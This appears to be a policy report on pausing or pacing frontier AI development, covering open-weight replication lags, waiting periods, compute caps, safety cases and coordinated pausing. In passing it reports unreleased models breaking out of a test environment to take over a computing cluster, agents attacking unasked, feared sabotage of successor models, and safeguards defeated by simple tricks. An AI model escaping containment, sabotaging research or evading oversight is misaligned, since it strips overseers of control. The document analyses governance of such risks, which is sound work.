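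When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, however, the lag was only 64 days. It had grown to 93 days by December 3, though neither model had changed, because this method adds a day to the lag each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then the lag drops. The 64-day figure better shows how quickly a rival followed, while the 93-day figure shows how far behind the frontier a person who downloaded the best open model would be on December 3.

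Epoch AI instead averages over several models, and found that the best open-weight models between January and May 2026 were four months behind on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and a lag of about seven months on a visual test about assembling furniture. The gap in general ability therefore shows no sign of the narrowing that AISI saw in cyberattack ability.

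| Source and date | Follower | Ability | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyberattack | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattack | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattack | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyberattack | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
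| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

### Why the measurements differ

A model can be close behind the frontier in one ability and far behind in another. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out in July. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed on all 41 attempts to turn a browser flaw into an attack that runs the attacker's own code. The most capable closed models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for this gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained its model on Claude's answers would have few examples of that skill to copy.

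The choice of benchmark also affects the estimated gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. Those problems had become too easy to distinguish the two models, which scored 21% and 57% on ExploitBench. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks.

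Models can also do better on public tests than on new ones. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private.

A follower's published model may also be weaker than the one it could have built. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Moonshot could therefore have released a model that was better at hacking at the same time, and someone else could try to train the missing skill back in.

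Almost all of these measurements start from the date when a closed model became available. As Raschka notes, a laboratory may have had a private model with the same ability earlier. For a developer that halts before release, the measured lags may therefore be too short by however long its models usually stay private. A follower's staff may also be able to use an ability for some time before the model is released for download.

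### Why followers arrive sooner than the formula predicts

A follower six months behind would need more than half of the leader's training compute if g = 3, about a third if g = 10, and about an eighth if g = 60. Observed lags of a few months therefore suggest that followers have a lot of compute, that efficiency is rising faster than threefold a year, or that followers are getting help from the leader's work, and probably all three are true.

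The best-known followers are small only compared with OpenAI or Google. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but a company with that valuation can raise money for large training runs. The values R = 10 and R = 100 describe a university group or a small start-up better than they describe Z.ai.

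Copying helps followers even more. In an early example that Ho cites, researchers distilled a language model called BERT into a smaller one that kept 97% of its abilities and needed 3% of the training compute, a reduction of about 33 times. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of k, the lag becomes ln(R/k) / ln g. With k = 33 and g = 3, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about one year instead of 4.2. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would already have enough, and its lag would depend on how quickly it could collect the leader's answers and train on them. A reduction found with one small, old model may not carry over to a dangerous ability in a large one, but even a much smaller reduction would shorten the lag.

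The measured lags are an uncertain guide to how soon followers would catch up during a halt, because followers achieved them while leading developers were selling access to their models. A follower might take longer to match a model that had stayed private, and measures that make copying harder could add to the delay.

Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test of how soon others can follow. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but released it only to selected defenders of important software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Limited release therefore gave defenders about five months at most before an open-weight model had the same kind of ability.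 Anthropic has a reason to stress the danger because it competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model in cyberattack.

The test is only partial because having the same kind of ability does not mean being equally good at it. Z.ai could also have learned from other strong models that were on sale, such as GPT-5.5. A halt by every frontier developer would remove more of these sources than a halt by one company, so it should lengthen the lag by more, though no one has yet measured by how much.

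The formula remains useful for a group that trains entirely on its own. Most groups have other options, such as waiting for a well-funded follower to publish its weights, and each group will take the quickest one.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

The lag formula concerns the cost of training a model, which largely determines when another group can first build one with the same ability. The cost of running the finished model determines how many people can afford to use it and how often. Both costs are falling, but a figure for one can't be used for the other.

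*The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Better methods accounted for a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers accounted for the rest. These are falls in what users pay for an answer, so they don't show what a rival must spend on training. The upper figure of 10 is therefore a poor value for g, even though the formula would then give a lag that looks plausible, one year for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

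Running costs are already low. In AISI's July study, a full 100-million-token attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far, but it was also much cheaper on short tasks that it and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50. By December, according to Martin, each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If running costs kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $4 to $8 a year later.

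Results on real software are similar, but the cost is higher. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A criminal group could easily afford that, though a casual vandal could not.

Hardware adds a further delay for some users. The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Users who can rent a server avoid this delay, but those who won't, perhaps for fear of leaving a record, may get the ability several months after the weights come out.

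### Choosing an estimate for a halt

For a cyber ability, a decision-maker should start with the normal range of measured lags, 4 to 7 months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre appears to expect a similar lag. AISI cites the Centre's assessment that open-weight models will probably match the best closed models of December 2026 during 2027. The decision-maker should shorten the estimate if the ability went unnoticed for some time before the halt, or if a follower is known to have a strong unpublished model. They can lengthen it if the leader never released the model and its competitors have also halted, though the experience with Mythos Preview is a reason not to add much.

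Lags for other dangers need to be measured separately. AISI says its cyber results can't be used to infer lags in other fields. In biology, a follower might use a small specialised model, while automated AI research might require far more compute than running a hacking agent does. A decision-maker without a direct measurement could use the general lag of two to six months as a cautious starting point, but should plan for a wide range around it.

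Plans for defence should use the low end of the estimated range for the lag. Overestimating the lag would let the ability spread before defenders are ready, whereas underestimating it would mean they rushed their preparations and perhaps spent more than they needed to.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a frontier developer's tests show that an unreleased model can carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, and the developer halts the same day. Its engineers need 12 months to build adequate protections. The first follower will publish an open-weight model with the same ability after 6 months. Defenders need 9 months to repair the most important software, and they can use the halted model for that work. All three periods start on the day of the halt. The 6-month figure is within the range AISI measured, but the other two are invented.

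If the developer had released the model immediately with weak protections, attackers would have had the ability for nine months before defences were ready. The halt shortens this period to three months, from month 6 to month 9. Extending the halt can't shorten it further, because by then the danger comes from the follower's model. Eliminating the period would require delaying the follower by three months, finishing the defences three months sooner, or some of each.

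The result is sensitive to the replication lag. The dangerous period shrinks to two months if the lag is seven months and grows to five if the lag is four. It also grows to five months if the true lag is six months but nobody noticed the ability for the first two.

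## Choosing what to stop: release, internal use, training or research

The developer in the example held back its model's release but let its engineers and defenders keep using it. It could also have stopped its own staff from using the model, delayed training the next one, or cut back the research that leads to new models. Stopping work at an earlier stage prevents more kinds of harm, but the developer gives up more, and people may lose tools they need to fix the problem.

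### Holding back a release

Holding back a release keeps the model away from customers who would misuse it and rivals who would copy it. The developer loses the income from the new model, and the public loses any good that customers would have done with it. But the developer can keep selling its previous model, so a release is usually the cheapest thing to stop.

Thieves can still take the weights of an unreleased model, and the model can still do harm from inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, several copies worked together to break out of their test environment and take over an OpenAI computing cluster.

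A long delay before release also lets a company's staff use more capable models than everyone else can. IFP warns that the company could gain great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion. Outsiders would also know less about how capable the best models were. Giving selected defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, narrows the gap only slightly.

### Stopping internal use

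If a company stops its staff from running a model, and stops tests in which the model can act on other systems, it prevents accidents like the one at Hugging Face. The model also can't sabotage the company's research or speed up work on its successor. However, someone could still steal the weights, and research continues with older models.

The more a company's research relies on AI, the more it would slow if the company stopped using its newest AI tools. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because when researchers get more done, their company has a strong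 reason to give them more compute, which also speeds up progress. Taking away the newest AI tools would therefore undo most of the past year's speed-up if METR is right, but less than half of it if Tadepalli is right.

A complete ban would also delay safety work, so a company may prefer to forbid only the use that worries it most, such as developing more capable successors.

### Delaying a training run

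Delaying a training run doesn't reduce the risks from the current model, but nobody can steal or misuse the next one until it exists. A delay therefore makes sense when tests of the current model suggest that the next one will need better security than the company has.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that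 build its models.

Press reports disagreed about what had stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in general release, whereas Amodei described a delay to pretraining. A pause in release would still have allowed Anthropic to train the model and use it internally.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a delay like this changes. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on their later training, as it might have done anyway. Only someone who could see how the company was using its chips would know.

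Research on methods continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better ones. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the unused improvements a "software overhang". They could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumes, and a rival could steal them in the meantime. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and campaigns for slowing it down.

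### Stopping research

A halt to research prevents the overhang from building up and gives followers fewer new methods to copy, but it does not make existing models less dangerous. It also has the largest downside of the four halts, because it delays every later model and any good those models would do.

A company that stops only dangerous research has to decide which research is dangerous, and work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a crude rule, proposed only as a stopgap, that companies must spend all their computing power on serving customers. An inspector could check this fairly easily, but the rule would also stop any safety research that needed the companies' chips.

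In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting progress and later resuming it from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing seems more sensible to him because a government could slow development when security and institutions were falling behind and speed it up again once they had caught up. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve.

IFP tried to define what pacing would mean after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called in July for the ability to pace automated AI research. Under its definition, the government identifies which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. That work would include serving customers, building new applications, and making further automation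 safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences.

IFP wants early measures to be worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be small, to avoid penalising the more cautious companies, and to be hard for officials to misuse. This should make its version of pacing easier for sceptics to accept. But IFP says AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so a company could comply fully and still reach a dangerous ability sooner than at the current pace. IFP also leaves open where the thresholds should be. The three measures below are more specific, and each could slow research without stopping it.

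### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer may not use a newly finished model to build more capable ones until a fixed time has passed. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified government agency lengthen this substantially. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, which then build theirs, without any human involvement or understanding. During the wait, the developer could still sell the model, test it and use it for safety work. Testers would have that time to look for signs of sabotage before the model could influence its successor.

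To enforce the rule, an inspector needs to know when training finished and what the company has used the model for since. Companies often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so the finishing date may be unclear. Under SB 27, a California bill introduced on December 8, the period starts when the weights last changed, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the inspector would also have to measure capabilities. A company could try to avoid that version by making a series of improvements, each too small to count as significant.

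A company could also run the new model on chips that the inspector didn't know about. If the model had already been released, the company could pay an outside firm to do research with it and hand over the results. It could also use a rival's newest model instead of its own. Lifland therefore thinks that an auditor would need to account for all the company's computing power and distinguish the company's own work from its customers'. A rule that also barred customers from using new models for AI research would close some of these gaps, but someone would have to monitor the customers.

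Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly short, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland and colleagues had suggested in August that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That would also postpone when a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

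### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
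|---|---:|---:|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same method, the six-week delay to Anthropic's pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The 14-day wait looks several times more effective because it applies to every model, while the training delay affects one run and lets research continue. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the estimate can both be right, since he is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race. The estimate also excludes the benefit of training the model under better security.

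Each of these estimates is the median of a wide range of outcomes, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer. For the 60- to 90-day period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the practice continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The estimates also depend on how much AI speeds up research, and METR and Tadepalli disagree about that even for the past year at a single company.

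Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model as far as superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. This shows that Lifland's figures aren't just a result of his choice of milestones, but it isn't independent evidence, because any mistake in the model would affect both sets of results.

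Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because researchers keep working during the wait, using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Each new model arrives a little late, and the lost time accumulates over several generations, but in the 60-day case it adds up to little more than two waits. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If this model of the delays is roughly right, his waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time.

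### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The most detailed proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Under this proposal, the company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with which model or data. It would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Capabilities research includes experimenting with new methods, making training data, training better models, and running AI agents that help with any of these. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

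Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with two invented disclosures:

| Use of the company's compute | No cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research, including customers' work later used in training | 66% | 20% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

We can roughly estimate the effect with a formula that Tadepalli uses, in which software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. Cutting C from 66% to 20% of total compute leaves about 30% of the original amount. If labour stays the same, progress falls to 0.30^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed. But AI agents also need compute, and their work counts towards the cap. If AI did all the labour and its output fell in proportion to its compute,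 progress would fall to about 30%.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in a post also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. Amodei's waiting period would cause much shorter delays, but the comparison favours the cap because a 15% limit is severe and a 60-day wait is short. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong forum post by elifland and romeo (2026), compares the two measures more generally and judges caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better.

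A percentage cap also weakens as a company's compute grows. Suppose a company cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute and then tripled its total compute every year. After about 16 months, it would be using as much compute for research as before the cap, though still less than it would have used without one. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed limit, such as 10% of the compute a company uses at the end of 2026.

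The easiest way to evade a cap on capabilities research is to call the research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities research, even though this would catch some harmless projects. They would worry much less about work that uses little compute. Lifland and colleagues would instead require a company to use perhaps 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The auditor wouldn't have to judge whether the published research was really about safety, because a company would gain little from advances that its rivals could read.

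A company could also hide chips or do its research on someone else's. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

Caps cost a company less than leaving chips idle would, because it can sell the spare computing power to customers. Some of that computing power might be better used for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. Both results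 were within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. They depend on safety research reliably reducing the danger, and taking compute from customers doesn't delay dangerous abilities. Still, they suggest that a regulator should consider the amount of safety research as carefully as the cap.

### Permission that depends on a safety case

A regulator could instead let a company train or use a model only if it produces an adequate safety case. An assessor would look at what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, how hard it would be to steal, and the evidence about its aims. Amodei's principles include something close to this. He wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training or use that pose an unacceptable risk, and he would pace development by stopping models that cross capability thresholds unless safety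 and security have improved to match. Government-licensed outside organisations could do some of the testing.

In principle, a limit on risk is the best targeted of the three measures. A harmless model could go ahead, and a company that found a slower but safer way to build AI would benefit from using it. Lifland and colleagues themselves said that the ideal system would probably be a limit of this kind, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, if regulators could run it well.

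Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that they can't do so yet. Nobody knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement while the company pressed them to approve. While complying with such a rule, a company could choose favourable tests, write a long and confusing argument, and win official approval for something dangerous. Assessors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. METR's doubts about Anthropic's August report support part of Westover's argument.

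Westover also objects to waiting until a model is nearly dangerous. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. By then a thief could steal the methods for building the dangerous model, even if the company never used the model itself. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, but slowing down now would show them that the company was serious.

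Some of these objections apply less to Amodei's version than to the one Westover describes, which blocks only the use of a finished model. Amodei would let the government stop training too, and he considers security as well as safety. His waiting period would also slow research before any assessor had found a particular model dangerous. But someone would still have to decide whether the improvements in safety are adequate. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, and accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable. He considers even a flawed process better than leaving the decision to the companies.

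The two sides disagree more deeply about how long the problem will take to solve. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes this as a belief that competent work and moderate caution will be enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards far too low for future systems. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Safety-case conditions and a short waiting period may be enough if the remaining problems need only a few more months of work, but if they need many years, neither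 these measures nor a compute cap would provide enough time.

An auditor can check a compute cap by counting chip-hours, without knowing how dangerous a model is, although classifying the computing jobs still takes judgement. Because a cap doesn't measure danger, it may slow harmless work or fail to stop a dangerous project that needs little compute. A government could therefore use a cap while the science of safety cases improves, and keep the power to block a particular model when the evidence against it is clear.

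### Matching the stop to the danger

If the danger is that customers will use a model for cyberattacks, the developer should hold back general release, tighten its security and give defenders access. Stopping all internal use would slow the repairs. If the developer can't protect the weights of its next model, it should delay the training run. If the danger is that the model will sabotage its successor or speed up research beyond human control, holding back the release does almost nothing to reduce the danger, so the developer has to limit internal use and research.

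For the last danger, elifland and romeo would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, since the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more lasting benefits. A company acting alone can start with the waiting period because it can apply that to its own staff the same day. The cap takes longer because the company must first log and classify its work. Outsiders will need much the same records before they can trust the company to keep to either measure.

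All of these measures also use up part of the leader's head start. A two-month delay would take about a third to a half of the 4- to 7-month lag that AISI measured in cyberattack capability, if followers kept up their pace despite having less to copy. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage doesn't protect against small developers at home. SB 27's limits, for example, apply only to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, so a smaller company could continue at full speed.

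## Getting developers and researchers to stop voluntarily

A company can adopt any of these measures without waiting for a law, but if it acts alone, it carries the burden while its rivals share the benefit and may win its customers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement in July by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

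### Why one company rarely stops alone

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, have both found a dangerous ability in their models. Each expects to earn $20 billion over the next year (all figures here are invented). If only one stops, it loses $14 billion of business to the other. Each company that continues might also cause a serious accident, which would bring lawsuits and lost trust for the whole industry. On average, this risk costs A and B $10 billion each for every company that continues.

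The middle column of the table gives the results in billions of dollars. The last column adds a third company, C, which never agreed to stop and always continues. Companies that continue share the lost business equally.

| Choice | A and B only | With C |
|---|---:|---:|
| A and B both stop | 20 each | −4 each |
| Only A stops | A −4, B 24 | A −14, B 7 |
| A and B both continue | 0 each | −10 each |

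Without C, company A earns more by continuing, whatever B does. It earns $24 billion instead of $20 billion if B stops, and breaks even instead of losing $4 billion if B continues. B faces the same choice, so both continue and earn nothing, although each would have earned $20 billion if both had stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

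With C in the market, A and B still do better if both stop than if both continue, but the advantage falls from $20 billion each to $6 billion. The reward for breaking an agreement to stop rises from $4 billion to $11 billion, which makes the agreement harder to keep.

Short halts are easier to get voluntarily. In the two-company example, a company comes out ahead by stopping alone if the business it loses is worth less than the $10 billion accident risk it avoids creating. A halt of a few weeks might cost much less than that, which may be why OpenAI was willing to hold back its largest Astra training run for three weeks, and Anthropic to delay pretraining for six, without a matching promise from anyone. An indefinite halt could cost far more.

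Companies can also make longer halts possible by promising to stop only for as long as their rivals do. A company that cheats then gains only until the others notice and resume work. For this to work, companies need some way to see what their rivals are doing and an agreement on what should trigger a halt.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such an agreement. It has five steps:

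1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, investigates why it failed and builds protections.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

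During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research, so that outsiders couldn't use it to catch up. Since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, developers in the scheme would not publish the weights of frontier models at all. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether developers should stop the research itself. They suggest making the standard for resuming stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

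OpenAI's halt in August 2026 reached only the second step. The company publicly announced its concern about Astra, which would have counted as notifying other developers under the scheme. But Anthropic had no obligation to respond, and it decided its own models needed no pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe several ways to put the scheme into practice. In the easiest, companies publish their test results, and outside researchers and campaigners publicly press them to stop if the results look bad. This needs no negotiation and can start immediately, but a company can choose favourable tests or ignore the criticism. Public attention may also fade if years pass without a pause.

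A stronger option would be a contract in which the companies agree to hire outside testers, tell one another about failed tests, and pay a penalty if they don't pause. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes. A company might still decide that breaking the contract was worth the penalty, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. Each company could instead sign a separate agreement with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which would make pausing a condition of membership.

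Under another version, all the companies would hire the same auditor. It would test every frontier model, notify the other companies when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. Alaga and Schuett consider this particularly promising, though they think the law should eventually require pauses. In 2023, they knew of only one organisation able to do the job, ARC Evals, now METR. METR has since tested models from several companies, but no company has given it the power to order a pause. Companies may be reluctant to because a single pause could cost them billions of dollars.

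### Competition law, disputed results and outsiders

An agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts might not accept public safety as a defence.

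They suggest that companies make separate promises without discussing them, or have an auditor relay test results so that the companies never communicate directly. But with separate promises, a company has no contract to enforce if a rival breaks its word. The companies could also consult the competition authorities before signing anything, and should do so well before a model fails a test, because a legal review could take longer than the replication lag.

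Even with a legal agreement, companies may dispute the test results. Everyone has to pause when one company's model fails, so even companies whose models passed have a reason to question the result. A leading company might exaggerate a danger to hold back its rivals, or a trailing one might do so to catch up. Companies could also train their models to pass the tests. Alaga and Schuett propose secret test questions and protection for whistleblowers, but they leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause.

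Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a serious gap. In explaining its policy change in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its biological testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. A company this unsure about its own model would struggle to persuade its rivals to stop.

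Developers outside the scheme are harder to deal with, and Alaga and Schuett accept that a single one could cause severe harm. In 2023, they thought people worried too much about China catching up, because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models. The last reason no longer holds, as Moonshot and Z.ai have shown, and a long pause could now use up the leader's whole head start.

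### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

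Anthropic gave two reasons besides competition and ambiguous test results. Governments had acted slowly and now put more emphasis on competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build some of the protections that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

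Anthropic says it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the future standards loosely enough to meet easily. Dropping it openly was more honest, but it means the company no longer commits to stopping if it can't make a model safe, unless its competitors' position meets certain conditions.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind.

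These conditions make some sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where it is safer for a company to promise that it will stop if the others do. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions apply, and admits that it will often lack the information to know. Rivals therefore can't trust its promise much.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. So Anthropic didn't break its policy, but a promise made on those terms could guarantee little. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May. When a company can rewrite its commitments this easily, others can't plan around them without some outside constraint on the company.

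### Calls to slow down, and the rivals' replies

The employees' statement in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research, but it did not promise a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported over 1,200 signatures the day after publication, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

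Some signatories added comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only internationally and could make things worse if done badly. The statement therefore shows that many people inside the companies want the option to slow down, but not that they agree on when or how to use it.

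Amodei had changed his mind that year. In January, he considered slowing down fundamentally impossible because authoritarian countries would continue, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). By September, he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

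Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, so the competition-law problem that Alaga and Schuett had raised three years earlier remained unsolved.

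The only step Anthropic took alone in September made its work easier to inspect but did not slow it down. Puel calls such measures modest, but they were a sensible place to start, because rivals are more likely to slow down together if someone they trust can check that the others are slowing down too.

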